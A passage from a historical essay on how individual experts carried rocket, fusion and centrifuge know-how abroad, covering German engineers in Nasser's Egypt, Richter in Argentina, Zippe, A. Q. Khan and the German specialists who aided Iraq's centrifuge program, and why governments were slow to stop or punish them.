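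Austrian police could not confirm that he had any of the doctorates he claimed, and he had once tried to sell a radiation device called the "Cobaltron 2000," which existed only as a wooden model. Israeli technical experts doubted his story, but the Mossad's director, Isser Harel, was already convinced that Egypt's program threatened Israel's existence.

Harel persuaded three Israeli journalists to investigate the Germans, partly for their newspapers and partly as spies. This caused a panic in the spring of 1963. Howard, in *Nasser's 'Nazi Rockets'*, describes reports of atom bombs, poison gases, "fatal microbes" and "death rays." Peres then had the defense ministry and the armed forces review the evidence, and they found no proof that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction. They considered Joklik a crook and a charlatan. Harel resigned on March 25. Four days later, The Spectator's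 *Rumours of Rockets* (1963) pointed out that rockets were of little use without nuclear warheads, and that Israel was much closer to having those than any Arab country was.

Several other governments investigated the claims and agreed with the Israeli review. The American estimate of May 1963 found no attempt to buy radioactive isotopes in the quantities such weapons would need, and stated that Egypt could not produce radiological weapons or, in the foreseeable future, nuclear ones. West German officials also found no evidence for the claims. An expert at the Basel trial testified that cobalt-60 was extremely dangerous but that nobody could scatter it in the way Joklik described. The world also produced so little cobalt-60 that sellers would have noticed a large order.

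Joklik may still have sent a small amount of cobalt-60 to a doctor, who could have wanted it for treating cancer. But nobody has found the weapons program he described. The missile program was real, and so was Pilz's order for 900 rockets, but Harel was wrong to think the program included the warheads Joklik described.

### Why Bonn did not call them home

The West German government said from 1962 on that it had no legal means to stop its citizens from signing private contracts abroad. The constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees freedom of movement in Article 11 and free choice of occupation in Article 12. Hans Globke, the chancellor's chief of staff, said at a meeting in the chancellery on March 26, 1963, that the government did not want Germans building weapons in areas of tension, but that a law to prevent it was hardly possible. He suggested finding the scientists other jobs.

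The law limited Bonn less than this suggests. In 1957 the Federal Constitutional Court heard the case of Wilhelm Elfes, a politician who had been refused a passport renewal. It held that Article 11 protects only movement within West Germany, and that leaving the country falls under a weaker, general right to freedom. The court upheld the refusal because passport law let officials deny a passport to anyone who endangered important interests of the state. Bonn could have tried to deny passports to engineers who had not yet left or whose passports were expiring, and Peres publicly suggested restricting the engineers' passports. But the government would have had to argue that rockets for Egypt harmed West Germany, and many of its diplomats believed that a quarrel with Egypt would do more harm.

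West German officials worried mainly about East Germany. Under the Hallstein Doctrine, Bonn claimed to be the only legitimate German government and threatened to break relations with countries that recognized East Germany. The foreign ministry feared that if it recalled the engineers, Arab states would do so and the doctrine would collapse. Officials also expected Nasser to replace the West Germans with specialists from the Soviet bloc. This reasoning reversed the argument for denial, since it favored leaving West Germans in Cairo to keep Soviet engineers from taking their places.

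Heinrich Gronau, who had directed the jet fighter work at Helwan, went to the West German embassy in Cairo in the summer of 1962 and said he wanted to go home. According to his account in JTA's *German Scientist Says Bonn Knew Its Men Were Aiding Nasser Jet Program*, the military attaché urged him to stay and said that the defense minister, Franz Josef Strauss, wanted this too. Gronau had an interest in sharing the blame, but his story matches the reasoning in the foreign ministry's own files.

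Other parts of the government took the opposite approach. In 1961 the transport minister, Hans-Christoph Seebohm, whose ministry helped pay for the Stuttgart institute, demanded that it expel everybody involved with Egypt. His pressure led Sänger, the team's best-known member, to end his work in Cairo early, and Sänger later became a professor in West Berlin. It also made his colleagues more dependent on Nasser, because they had lost their jobs in Stuttgart and moved to Egypt for good.

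The Bundestag and the press debated a law to bring the engineers home. The government's spokesman, Karl-Günther von Hase, said it wanted a solution, but one that did not violate constitutional rights or single out a particular group. It is hard to see what law could have met that second condition and still reached Pilz. Elsässer quotes the *Guardian* as reporting that the Arab lobby in Bonn, supported by heavy industry, opposed the law more actively the longer the argument went on. His article is openly hostile to the government, but it is undisputed that parliament did not pass such a law. According to Elsässer, a comparable law came only in 1990, after another scandal over German missile technology in the Arab world.

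Ludwig Erhard, who became chancellor in October 1963, told reporters that only two of the experts had a tainted past and that the matter did not deserve a major political campaign. By the next summer, Israeli officials had concluded that the legal difficulties were a pretext for delay. They were probably partly right, because the West German government faced a legal problem but had little wish to solve it.

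### American pressure

The United States wanted to limit the arms race but put little pressure on West Germany. In the summer of 1963, President Kennedy sent John McCloy to talk to Nasser. The U.S. State Department's *Topical List of Documents* lists two reports from McCloy on meetings about an arms-control agreement. That November, Israeli intelligence officers showed the Americans their evidence on the missiles, according to a document in the Jewish Virtual Library. The American estimate that the missiles had trifling value followed three weeks later.

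When Israel's new prime minister, Levi Eshkol, visited Washington in 1964, he unsuccessfully asked the Americans to intervene in Bonn. They told him that only a handful of the people in Egypt were real scientists and that the rest were mechanics. An undated JTA report says about 60 aircraft technicians went to Egypt despite American efforts to prevent it and attempts by Messerschmitt and two other companies to dissuade their employees.

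The United States would have had trouble stopping its own engineers from working on Egypt's rockets. When reports appeared that two Americans were doing so, officials knew of no law against it unless the men had held government jobs or contracts and gave away secrets, according to JTA's *State Dept Evasive on Americans Working on Military Rockets in Egypt*. The State Department said it could neither confirm nor deny the reports.

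### Austria's answer

Israel later made the same complaint to Austria and got much the same answer. Austria's foreign minister, Bruno Kreisky, visited Cairo in March 1964 and praised the Austrians there for helping to industrialize the country. Brandner was in the audience. Golda Meir, Israel's foreign minister, then protested about reports of some 350 Austrians at Helwan. The Austrian government replied that its constitution guaranteed freedom of movement and that very few of them were building aircraft. When an Israeli official suggested that the work violated Austria's neutrality, an Austrian diplomat said that neutrality bound the state and not its citizens.

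Peres asked how smuggling technical knowledge differed from smuggling weapons, and urged Austria to threaten the engineers with loss of citizenship. But a 1965 Austrian law ended the automatic loss of citizenship for Austrians who entered another state's service. They would lose it only if they harmed important Austrian interests.

Kreisky was more candid in private, telling the cabinet in January 1965 that the Austrians were indeed working in the war industry. Israel had already given him a list of Brandner, about 15 other engineers, 35 technicians and nine Austrian supplier companies. He hoped the Austrians would gradually withdraw, and joked that they would return to their native mountains sooner if tax law let them bring their money home.

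By March 1965 some Israeli officials were telling the Austrian embassy that Brandner's team was less valuable than they had thought, and that Nasser could easily find a better one, possibly in East Germany. Abba Eban, a senior minister, reportedly thought it would be clumsy to stop Nasser from wasting his money, since Israel was better off if he built bad aircraft than if he bought good ones. The officials added that they could not say this in public.

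### The crisis of 1965

The diplomatic crisis Bonn had feared came anyway, mainly for other reasons. In October 1964 the press revealed West Germany's secret arms deliveries to Israel. Erhard stopped them and offered Israel economic credits instead. Early in 1965 Nasser received the East German leader, Walter Ulbricht, as a head of state, which came close to recognizing East Germany. West Germany responded by establishing diplomatic relations with Israel, and ten of the Arab League's thirteen members, including Egypt, broke off relations with West Germany.

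Speier (1967), in *Crisis and Catharsis in the Middle East, 1965*, considers this a defeat for Nasser because East Germany's promises of economic aid did not make up for the West German aid he lost. West Germany had tolerated the engineers for years, partly to protect its relations with Egypt, and still had not acted against the engineers when it lost those relations.

Even then, West Germany did not call the engineers home. In March 1965 its senior diplomat in Cairo told his Austrian colleague that Bonn would not ask the experts to return because it wanted to keep economic and cultural ties for as long as possible. The break still weakened the engineers' position. Brandner complained to Kreisky in December that since he had been working "without European backing," the Egyptians had interpreted his contracts only in their own favor.

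### When the engineers left

The Germans left Egypt after 1963, although some accounts have them leaving by the end of that year and Brügge's *The missile development program in the UAR Egypt* puts their departure as early as 1962. The American estimate of December 1963 still projected that Egypt would deploy a few missiles by the middle of 1964, and newspapers reported Germans arriving as well as leaving for more than a year after that.

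JTA reported that at least five rocket experts, including Goercke, were back in West Germany. The Germans still in Cairo insisted that the rocket team was "virtually intact" and that there were two applicants for every vacancy. They had an interest in saying so, but JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* also reported more than 120 new arrivals since early December 1964, though most were probably aircraft technicians.

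Pilz left Egypt secretly in 1965. His lawyer confirmed that no Germans remained in senior posts in the missile program (JTA, *Egypt Loses All Major German Missile Experts Seeks to Replace Them*), but said that 20 to 25 Germans were still working on rockets (JTA, *German Rocket Experts Reported Supervised by Americans in Egypt*). In January 1966 the New Zealand Press Association's *Rocket Speed-Up In Egypt* reported that a German-American had replaced Pilz and that Egypt was trying to speed up the program. But a State Department cable of June 1966 referred to the program's "lagging progress" (Jewish Virtual Library, *Lyndon Johnson Administration*).

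| Date | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1961 | Sänger ends his work in Cairo | Riegler |
| Spring 1964 | About 100 foreign specialists leave Egypt | Riegler |
| December 1964 to early 1965 | Contracts expire, but more than 120 new Germans arrive | JTA |
| June 1965 | Pilz, the last senior German rocket engineer, resigns | New Zealand Press Association |
| July 1965 | Brandner announces that he is cutting his team by half | Riegler |
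| June 1967 | The remaining foreign rocket experts are about to leave, while about 250 foreign technicians still work on aircraft | Riegler |
| May 1969 | Egypt dismisses Brandner and the rest of the European staff | Riegler |

Egypt's rocket program lost its German leaders in 1964 and 1965 and its last foreign staff around mid-1967. The aircraft program lasted two years longer.

### Why they left

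Most of the senior engineers stayed in Egypt for well over a year after the bombs exploded in November 1962, and Pilz stayed for about two and a half years. The Jewish Virtual Library quotes the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman, who writes that nearly all the scientists accepted jobs that West Germany offered them, perhaps in fear for their lives, and that Egypt then gave up its plan. His account suggests that violence and job offers together succeeded quickly, which the dates do not support.

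In Pilz's case the violence may even have delayed his return. He said in the television interview that he did not plan to go home because the West German authorities had not sufficiently guaranteed his safety. In Cairo, he had the protection of the Egyptian police. Joklik told the Basel court that Krug's disappearance had frightened him into leaving Egypt, but he is an unreliable witness. The attacks may also have scared off suppliers and applicants who never appear in the records. Krug's removal must have made parts harder to buy for a time, but the campaign did not drive all the staff out of Factory 333.

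The job offers fit the dates better. West Germany joined a European satellite launcher program that started in 1962, and it was expanding a rocket test site at Lampoldshausen, near Stuttgart. The pay was good, and the work was close to what the engineers had done before they left for Egypt. Goercke, a colleague named Walter Schuran and five other technicians went back. Gronau was already working for a West German space research organization when he talked to the press. The Germans still in Cairo denied that higher salaries had drawn anyone away, but reports in the fall of 1964 said that about 125 of the 500 were planning to leave for better-paid work. Globke's suggestion of March 1963 probably did more than any threat to get the engineers to leave, and it required no new law.

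Egypt also treated the engineers badly, which made the decision to leave easier. By 1964 it had stopped paying some salaries and had tried to stop some of them from leaving, which may be why Pilz left in secret. It also canceled Kamil's contract after a dispute over money, and he told the specialists he had recruited to go home. A host that pays well can compete with offers from home, but Egypt was running out of foreign currency while West Germany was creating jobs.

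Technical failure better explains why the programs ended than why particular people left. A West German diplomat reported in June 1967 that the rockets would not be usable in the foreseeable future and that the Egyptian technicians lacked the knowledge to continue alone. The rockets had played no part in the war with Israel earlier that month. In 1969 Egypt decided that it was cheaper to import Soviet MiG fighters than to finish its own, and by Brandner's figures it wrote off 64 million Egyptian pounds. Riegler also blames the lack of an industrial base, poor staffing and cost overruns more than the Mossad. Brügge says that Egypt fired all its leftover rockets from storage in the 1973 war, but his page is unreliable on other dates.

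Brandner stayed the longest, leaving Cairo in August 1969. Before he left, he asked the Austrian embassy to send a manuscript on his results home by courier. The ambassador agreed because he did not want the research to end up only in Eastern hands, but the package never reached the foreign ministry in Vienna. Brandner later taught engine design in China.

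## Argentina, Pakistan and Iraq acquire nuclear expertise, 1948–1991

Nasser could watch Egypt's rockets fly, even though they had no guidance system. About ten years earlier, President Juan Perón of Argentina had backed a foreign expert whose results were much harder to see. In 1948 Ronald Richter, an Austrian-born physicist, persuaded Perón to pay for a power source based on nuclear fusion. Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei, heats the sun, but nobody had ever produced it in a controlled way.

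### Richter's fusion laboratory

Perón gave Richter a secret laboratory on Huemul Island, in a lake near San Carlos de Bariloche in Patagonia. Construction began in late 1949. In February 1951 Richter made measurements that he took as proof of fusion, and on March 24 Perón announced the success, promising cheap energy in half-liter and liter containers.

Foreign physicists did not believe the claim. According to Time's *Energy of the Pampas*, they still thought of it as "the baloney bomb" more than two weeks later, and few American physicists had heard of Richter, who said he had been in the field for 15 years. Perón decorated him anyway. Physics Today's *More on the Value of Ronald Richter's Work* recounts that Perón had also given Richter a blank check and made him his personal representative in the Bariloche area.

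Colonel González, the officer responsible for the project, began the first Argentine review of it after hearing complaints about Richter's extravagance and seeing no results. Puglisi writes that González consulted Enrique Gaviola, one of the country's best physicists, and then set up a committee that included professors from the naval school and the University of La Plata. Its members expressed serious doubts. But Richter stayed, and González left after a bitter argument with him. A naval officer who had been Perón's aide took over in 1952.

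Perón then appointed a five-member technical committee. It included José Balseiro, a young physicist whom the government called home a few months early from a fellowship in Manchester, and Mario Bancora, an electrical engineer. Richter demonstrated the apparatus for them, and each man tested the claim using his own method.

Balseiro's rough calculations from basic physics showed that Richter's method could not work. The committee concluded that the real temperature in the experiments was far below what fusion requires.

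Bancora recognized the equipment as a "singing arc," an electrical device about fifty years old that engineers had used in the early days of radio (Luzuriaga, *Even in Translation, Richter's 'Science' Unimpressive*, 2005). Richter had cited as evidence of fusion that his Geiger counters, which detect radiation, responded more strongly when he added hydrogen. Bancora pointed out that the arc produced electrical disturbances that set off the counters, and that hydrogen only raised the frequency. He built the same circuit in his own laboratory, put a Geiger counter a meter and a half away, and got the same response.

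The committee reported to Perón in September 1952. In December the *New York Times* carried an unconfirmed story, repeated in *Physics Today*, that the government had dismissed all three hundred workers on the island and arrested Richter.

The cost of Richter's project is uncertain. Physics Today says he spent at least $300 million in mid-1950s dollars, while other accounts give the same figure in 2003 dollars, which would make the cost several times smaller. The smaller sum is easier to believe, because the larger one would come to a million dollars for each of the project's three hundred workers.

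Argentina had a few competent physicists who could have examined Richter's results much earlier. Bancora needed to know only about radio circuits, not fusion, to judge them. Luzuriaga blames the delay on the secrecy around the project and on the physicists' political distrust of Perón's government. Perón had no scientist he trusted who was allowed to look at the machine. Richter never did follow-up experiments, and nobody made him do any.

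Richter brought no useful knowledge to Argentina, and no government seems to have minded losing him. Argentina did get a physics institute in Bariloche, which Balseiro founded in 1955. The United States may have gained more. *Proyecto Huemul*, from the international fusion project ITER, dates the true start of fusion research to a machine that the American physicist Lyman Spitzer had ready in the fall of 1953, and traces that work back to the stir over Perón's announcement.

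### Gernot Zippe brings the Soviet centrifuge west

Gernot Zippe, another Austrian, had helped develop a light, simple gas centrifuge that could enrich uranium while he was a captive in the Soviet Union. American scientists had tried centrifuges during the war but gave up because the machines kept breaking down.

The CIA did not at first recognize the significance of the Soviet centrifuge. In 1955 it questioned a machinist who had come back from the institute where Zippe worked. He named Zippe (with the wrong first name) and drew a centrifuge, but also repeated a colleague's opinion that nobody could expect the method to work on an industrial scale. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear work, brought Zippe to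 Washington for a full briefing early in 1957. In 1958 the commission hired him to reproduce the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia, and he did so in a small laboratory within about two years. The commission then had Union Carbide develop the design further. According to Kemp, a team of no more than 15 people learned within 15 months to make every part and to run a set of connected centrifuges.

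Zippe is one of the clearest cases of a single person carrying a technology across a border. Britain's Los Alamos veterans had each seen only a fraction of the work on the bomb, but a centrifuge is a small machine, and one engineer could know most of it. After the Soviet cooling-off period, Zippe's knowledge was a few years old but still useful to the Americans, who were further behind than that.

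They also had a great deal that Zippe did not bring, such as good workshops and an experienced contractor. Union Carbide tried to estimate how much this mattered. In 1960, and again in 1964, it forecast how many years different countries would need to build a centrifuge plant for weapons:

| Type of country | 1960 forecast | 1964, without American knowledge | 1964, with American knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
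| Highly industrial, such as West Germany or Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Intermediate, such as Israel or Brazil | 6.5 | about 9 | about 7 |
| Non-industrial, such as Cuba or Egypt | 8, with help from an industrial country | could not do it | about 9, with advisers and imported equipment |

According to the 1964 figures, knowing what the Americans knew would save an industrial country three years and an intermediate country two. The poorest countries could build a plant only if they had this knowledge and could also hire advisers and buy the equipment. These are forecasts by one contractor, and the first column differs a lot from the second, so I would not rely on any single number.

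The gap between having advisers and not having them is the more believable part.

### A request for secrecy

The United States had already used its power over West Germany to keep centrifuges from Brazil. In 1954 Brazil's research council secretly sent three chemists to learn from Wilhelm Groth, a scientist in Bonn who had worked on centrifuges for Germany's wartime nuclear project. It also openly asked the occupying powers for permission to buy three small centrifuges from a German company. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015) shows that the State Department considered the sale "contrary to U.S. interests" and that the occupation authorities refused it. Brazil got its centrifuges a few years later, when West Germany was free to make its own decisions.

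By 1960 Zippe's results had made American officials much more worried about centrifuges. Atomic Energy Commission officials told other agencies that about twenty countries could build a plant able to supply ten bombs a year. Secretary of State Christian Herter and the commission's chairman, John McCone, decided to ask the British, Dutch and West Germans to keep their centrifuge research secret, as the United States now intended to do with its own.

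There were good objections to secrecy. West Germany had promised not to make nuclear weapons, and secret nuclear research would look like a bomb program. The Germans had also already published much of their work, and British experts thought a determined country could use it to build a crude but usable plant. When McCone briefed a congressional committee that August, Senator Clinton Anderson asked how secret the centrifuge could be if the Russians had it. McCone thought the question was fair and admitted controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but he believed it was "worth trying."

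Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, made the best argument for trying to restrict the technology. He told the American delegation that the Germans had published their theory but not their practical know-how, and that this might be the key to restricting it. Brazil's case seemed to support him. When Senator Albert Gore Sr. asked whether Brazil could really not copy a machine it had bought, the commission's head of classification said that it could not, for "lack of knowledge."

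The Germans agreed to classify the centrifuge more readily than the Americans had expected, on condition that the talks stay confidential, but someone promptly leaked them to a trade publication. A German diplomat remarked that his government might be better off without classification if this was how the Americans practiced it. In October the *New York Times* put the story on its front page, so the effort to hide the centrifuge made it better known around the world. West Germany still classified the work, and the Dutch did the same early in 1961.

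Secrecy kept the number of people with access small. Burr gives two counts, 495 and 600, of the Americans cleared for centrifuge information by the end of 1966, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion. But the agreement covered only new work, and it relied on every company in three European countries to track who was reading what.

### A. Q. Khan at a Dutch subcontractor

Abdul Qadeer Khan was born in India in 1936, moved to Pakistan as a teenager and left in 1961 to study metallurgy in Europe. In 1972 he joined FDO, a Dutch engineering firm that was a subcontractor for Urenco, the company through which Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands enriched uranium with centrifuges. Although Khan was a Pakistani citizen, the Netherlands was the home state in this case, as the United States was for Qian, because he lived there and the secrets belonged to Urenco.

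Late in 1974 the Dutch branch of Urenco asked Khan to translate documents about the more advanced German centrifuges into Dutch. He had unsupervised access to the documents for 16 days, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005). That year he is also said to have written twice to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services, so Pakistan did not have to find or persuade him.

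In August 1975 a physicist at Pakistan's embassy in Belgium began ordering components from Urenco's suppliers. In October FDO moved Khan away from enrichment work after several incidents, including suspicious behavior at a nuclear trade fair in Basel, but he could still travel. In December he flew home from Amsterdam with his wife and two small daughters, according to *Peddling Peril* (Simon & Schuster).

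Khan brought Pakistan documents showing what to build and, from his three years at FDO, knowledge of which companies made the parts and whom to contact there. His knowledge of suppliers may have mattered as much as the documents. *Project Butter Factory* (Slijper, 2007), a Dutch campaigner's study of the supply network, follows Henk Slebos, a friend from Khan's student days in Delft who had also worked for a Urenco subcontractor. Slebos first flew to Pakistan in late 1976. He later said that he had delivered "the whole lot," from electronics to construction materials, and insisted that none of it was forbidden.

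The purchases involved perhaps a thousand companies, according to the physicist Zia Mian's foreword to Slijper's study. According to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade, Khan told an Egyptian newspaper in 1999 that his program had depended mainly on buying through front companies abroad, which added 15 to 25 percent to the price. Burr also concludes that espionage alone would not have been enough.

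Within a few years Pakistan had a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta. It first tested a bomb in May 1998, in response to Indian tests a few weeks earlier, so the test date is a poor measure of how long the work took. Pakistan also drew on more than Khan's expertise. It already had a separate nuclear weapons program when he came home, more than a hundred Pakistani scientists had trained in the United States, and China gave direct help.

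A. Q. Khan later passed centrifuge technology on to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Burr describes a dispute over whether this gave Iran a head start. Feroz Hassan Khan, who wrote a history of the Pakistani bomb, thinks it did. Kemp argues that Iran could have developed its program more effectively with the simpler Soviet centrifuge that Zippe had worked on. If Kemp is right, expert help can also delay a host by committing it to a machine better suited to the expert's old employer than to the host's own factories.

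### What the Dutch knew, and what the CIA asked

The Dutch authorities had several warnings. Frits Veerman, a technician who worked with Khan at FDO, had seen sensitive papers at Khan's home. The Dutch Socialist Party's *How the Netherlands made it possible to create the Islamic nuclear bomb* (2016) says that he informed the security service around 1976 and that it already knew. Veerman lost his job. In 2020, a year before he died, a Dutch whistleblowers' authority recognized that he had been right to speak up.

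Slebos's former boss, Nico Zondag, also spoke up. Slebos had invited him to Pakistan to make a lot of money, and another time had shown up with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings. Zondag told Urenco's Dutch security staff, who by his account asked why he didn't go along to Pakistan and grab the suitcase. The security service considered investigating Slebos further but decided that it was not "opportune."

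Ruud Lubbers, who was minister of economic affairs in 1975 and prime minister in the 1980s, told Dutch radio in August 2005 that the CIA had asked the Netherlands not to detain Khan because it wanted to follow him and learn more. Expatica's *CIA asked us to let nuclear spy go* (2005) reports that the CIA asked twice, in 1975 and 1986. (Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request* mistakenly gives these years as the period of Khan's employment.) A State Department spokesman neither confirmed nor denied the account, saying the matter concerned "events long in the past," according to Dawn's *US plays down A.Q. Khan report*.

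Other accounts also describe two American requests but give different dates. The Carnegie chronology dates them to the late 1970s and early 1980s. An earlier *New York Times* report, as summarized by Stop Wapenhandel, dates one to the late 1970s and the other to the 1980s.

If the CIA first intervened in 1975, it let Khan leave with the documents. If it first intervened a few years later, he was already running a program in Pakistan, and the Dutch could have arrested him only on a visit. An arrest then might have disrupted his purchases but would not have recovered anything. The evidence for 1975 comes largely from Lubbers, who was recalling a conversation from thirty years earlier. Rediff quotes him as saying, "I seem to recall from those days." He also had some interest in sharing the blame for a Dutch failure. The United States probably did make some request, since it wanted Pakistan as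 an ally and made only half-hearted efforts to stop the Pakistani program. It is much less certain that the request came while Khan could still have been kept in Europe.

Lubbers also recalled that, before they heard from the Americans, the Dutch had considered barring Khan from re-entering the country. That would have made little sense, since Khan was leaving with what he wanted.

The Dutch government gave parliament a public report on the affair in February 1980. In 1983 a court convicted Khan in his absence of stealing enrichment secrets and sentenced him to four years in prison. Two years later another ruling overturned the verdict on a technicality, and the government dropped the matter. SpaceWar reports Lubbers's claim that it did this too on the CIA's advice. The authorities caught Slebos exporting equipment illegally in 1983, but he was only fined and went on supplying Khan. In 2005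 a court sentenced Slebos to a year in prison for later exports, with eight months suspended.

### German specialists sell their help to Iraq

Iraq started its centrifuge program in 1987 with an old, unclassified design by Jesse Beams, who led the research at the University of Virginia where Zippe had worked. By early 1988 Iraq was having trouble making the parts and running test machines. Kistemaker had predicted roughly this for a country that had the published literature but no practical know-how.

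Iraq found centrifuge expertise through H+H Metalform, a small German firm that it partly owned and whose machines could shape metal tubes for missiles. According to Rietz (2001), in the speech *German Companies, Deliveries to Areas of Tension*, banks had refused to finance a large Iraqi order, so Iraq advanced the money itself and took a share in the firm. Rietz was the lawyer who later defended Dietrich Hinze, one of the firm's owners. Hinze knew little about centrifuges, but in the spring of 1988 he had just hired Walter Busse, who was familiar with them.

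Busse had managed the production of centrifuge parts at MAN, a German company that worked for Urenco. Zippe said he had recruited Busse for the German program in the late 1960s, so Iraq's adviser was one person removed from the Soviet laboratory. Busse had retired and, according to a former colleague, was consulting because his son was in danger of losing his house. In Baghdad he looked through about 120 drawings and told the Iraqis which machines they needed and who sold them. He also gave them a name, which may have been his most valuable contribution. *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, an exportcontrols.info history based partly on interviews with the Germans and the Iraqis, notes that some of his knowledge was out of date.

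Bruno Stemmler, a former colleague, had run MAN's first laboratory for testing centrifuges until he lost the position in 1972, and he had resented the company ever since. In August 1988 he flew to Baghdad with a stack of documents 20 to 30 centimeters thick, some of them classified. Hinze saw them at the airport and asked for a seat in another part of the plane. Over dinner, Hinze asked whether this was dangerous. Stemmler answered that the documents were his own know-how and he could do what he wanted with it.

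The Iraqis took the documents the same evening, then questioned Stemmler for hours, often without his colleagues, because they thought he would say more alone. They valued his answers about as highly as the papers. He also made a fairly mundane repair to their faulty test equipment, which had been holding up the program. He expected to spend months in Iraq on another problem, because it "takes a long time to develop a feeling for the process."

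After this visit, Iraq switched to the type of centrifuge Zippe had pioneered. Senior Iraqis later said their failures with the Beams design had been worthwhile, because without them Stemmler's drawings "might have looked strange."

Stemmler brought in Karl-Heinz Schaab in 1989. Schaab had been a technician at MAN for twelve years, and the head of the Iraqi program called him "very good with his hands." He had left MAN in 1982 because he felt his superiors were taking credit for his inventions and keeping his name off the patents. His own small company had trouble finding skilled work, and he wanted better jobs for his employees. Iraq's first contract with him, worth about 500,000 marks, was for car armor plates. According to exportcontrols.info, the contract was partly a cover, although he did make the plates. He later sold Iraq test equipment and centrifuge parts and traveled to Baghdad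 to advise on their use.

Schaab also sold documents to the Iraqis in the fall of 1989. In *Personal Reflections on Cooperation with Iraq in the 1980s*, Schaab (2001) says that Stemmler left a set of drawings in a locker at a Vienna train station and gave him the key. Schaab took them to the Sheraton, where he asked for 150,000 marks. The Iraqis offered 60,000, and they settled on 100,000, which the Iraqis fetched in cash from their embassy. Schaab kept 80 percent. He maintains that he still believed Stemmler's story about a university research project in Baghdad, but concedes that he was naive and closed his eyes to certain things.

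### How close Iraq came

Iraq had not enriched a significant amount of uranium with centrifuges when the American-led bombing began in January 1991. It had run single machines for months in 1990, and international inspectors later thought it was close to being able to build and operate one with confidence. Iraq had reached this point less than three years after Busse's first visit, but an enrichment plant would have needed many centrifuges.

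The ISIS history on exportcontrols.info estimates that Iraq would have had enough enriched uranium for several bombs a year by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. This fits Union Carbide's 1964 forecast that a non-industrial country with advisers and imported equipment would need about nine years, or until 1996 if counted from 1987.

The estimate could still be too generous, because it assumes that the Germans and their suppliers would have carried on undisturbed and that Iraq could manage the work. In September 1989 Mahdi Obeidi, the head of the centrifuge program, begged Schaab to sign a delivery schedule that Schaab thought impossible. Obeidi was shaking, and said his superiors would cut off his head otherwise. Schaab signed after Hinze told him privately that he did not have to keep to it. Schaab also found that he had to explain everything over and over, and came to believe the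 Iraqis were afraid of making a mistake. Kemp has episodes like these in mind when he doubts that Iraq knew how to run a research program. Stemmler often told interviewers that it was a "long distance from design to a practical machine," though he also used this to excuse himself.

### From a short police visit to a treason trial

People at MAN knew as early as September 1988 that Stemmler and Busse were helping an Arab country with centrifuges. Stemmler kept asking former colleagues to join in, so somebody was bound to tell the authorities. In July 1989 the German police detained Stemmler, Busse, Hinze and another man, questioned them all day and let them go. Hinze thought the police mostly wanted to know whether everyone had filed the right export applications. They spent about 15 minutes with Schaab. Nobody faced charges, and all of them went on working for Iraq. The drawings in the Vienna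 locker changed hands a few months later.

A court convicted Schaab in 1993 of illegally exporting parts, which counted as a minor offense. Two years later Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had controlled the centrifuge program, defected to Jordan. Iraq decided to disclose much more about its nuclear work, including what the Germans had done. Schaab fled to Brazil in July 1996 and spent 15 months in jail there before the Brazilian supreme court refused to extradite him. He then went home voluntarily. (exportcontrols.info dates his return to September 1996, but it must have been 1998, since it followed the Brazilian ruling of that March.)

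Prosecutors charged Schaab with treason in February 1999. The treason law was aimed at spies for foreign governments and fit his case poorly, because he had acted for money and had not meant to betray his country. Almost every drawing he had sold was unclassified or carried the lowest marking, so prosecutors had to argue, successfully, that the full set was more secret than any single drawing.

Schaab pleaded guilty and was sentenced to five years, but served no more time in prison. Because of the conditions in the Brazilian jail, the court counted each month he had spent there as three, which gave him credit for 45 months. German practice also let prisoners off the last third of a sentence, so he had to serve 40 months. He paid 80,000 marks in fines and fees. His lawyer, again Rietz, had threatened a long public trial if the sentence was not reduced, which would probably have embarrassed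 MAN and the government.

The other specialists were not punished for the centrifuge work. Stemmler and Busse died before Kamel defected. In 1994 or 1996, depending on the account, a court sent H+H's owners to prison for helping Iraq's missile and conventional arms programs, but prosecutors never charged them over the centrifuges.

### Why the penalties came so late

| Person | Gave help | First known warning | First penalty |
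| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Khan | 1974 onward | By October 1975 | Conviction in 1983, overturned two years later |
| Slebos | About 1976 onward | About 1976 | Fine, after he was caught in 1983 |
| Stemmler and Busse | 1988 onward | September 1988, at MAN | None |
| Schaab | 1989–1990 | July 1989 | Minor conviction in 1993, treason in 1999 |

Stolen knowledge is hard to spot because the owner still has it, but in every case in the table somebody had a warning within about a year, usually because a colleague had noticed something. The delay came afterward, so detection does not appear to have been the main problem.

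West Germany's weak enforcement of export controls was partly political. Pakistan was an American ally, and in the late 1980s many Western governments saw Iraq as a useful opponent of Iran. By Rietz's account, the German intelligence service had even trained Iraqi agents. West Germany also wanted to sell machinery. Its export office had too few staff, and one of its former officials was advising companies on how to get applications approved, including by submitting them when a less strict official was on duty. Rietz was paid to make his clients look less guilty, but his complaint that Germany's enforcement was "no brilliant achievement" is hard to dispute.

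Intelligence services had their own reason to delay an arrest, since a suspect left free could lead them to a foreign program. If the CIA did ask the Dutch to leave Khan alone, it did so for this reason, but it seems to have gained rather little, given how long his network survived.

The law also controlled goods much more effectively than advice. A customs officer can stop a machine at the border, and the German police knew what to ask about export forms. But to prove what Schaab had told the Iraqis, or sold them in a hotel, prosecutors needed evidence from Iraq. They got it only because Iraq had lost a war and had inspectors on its territory. Pakistan was not under inspection after a defeat, and Khan served none of his Dutch sentence.

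## A West German rocket company moves to Zaire and Libya, 1975–1987

The Germans who helped Iraq could work quietly for a while, because each of them needed little more than a plane ticket and some drawings. OTRAG, a private West German rocket company, instead moved its work abroad as a company, as the Chinese AI company Manus later did when it relocated to Singapore. OTRAG needed investors, a factory and a very large launch site, and could not keep any of them secret for long.

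### Rockets made of pipes and valves

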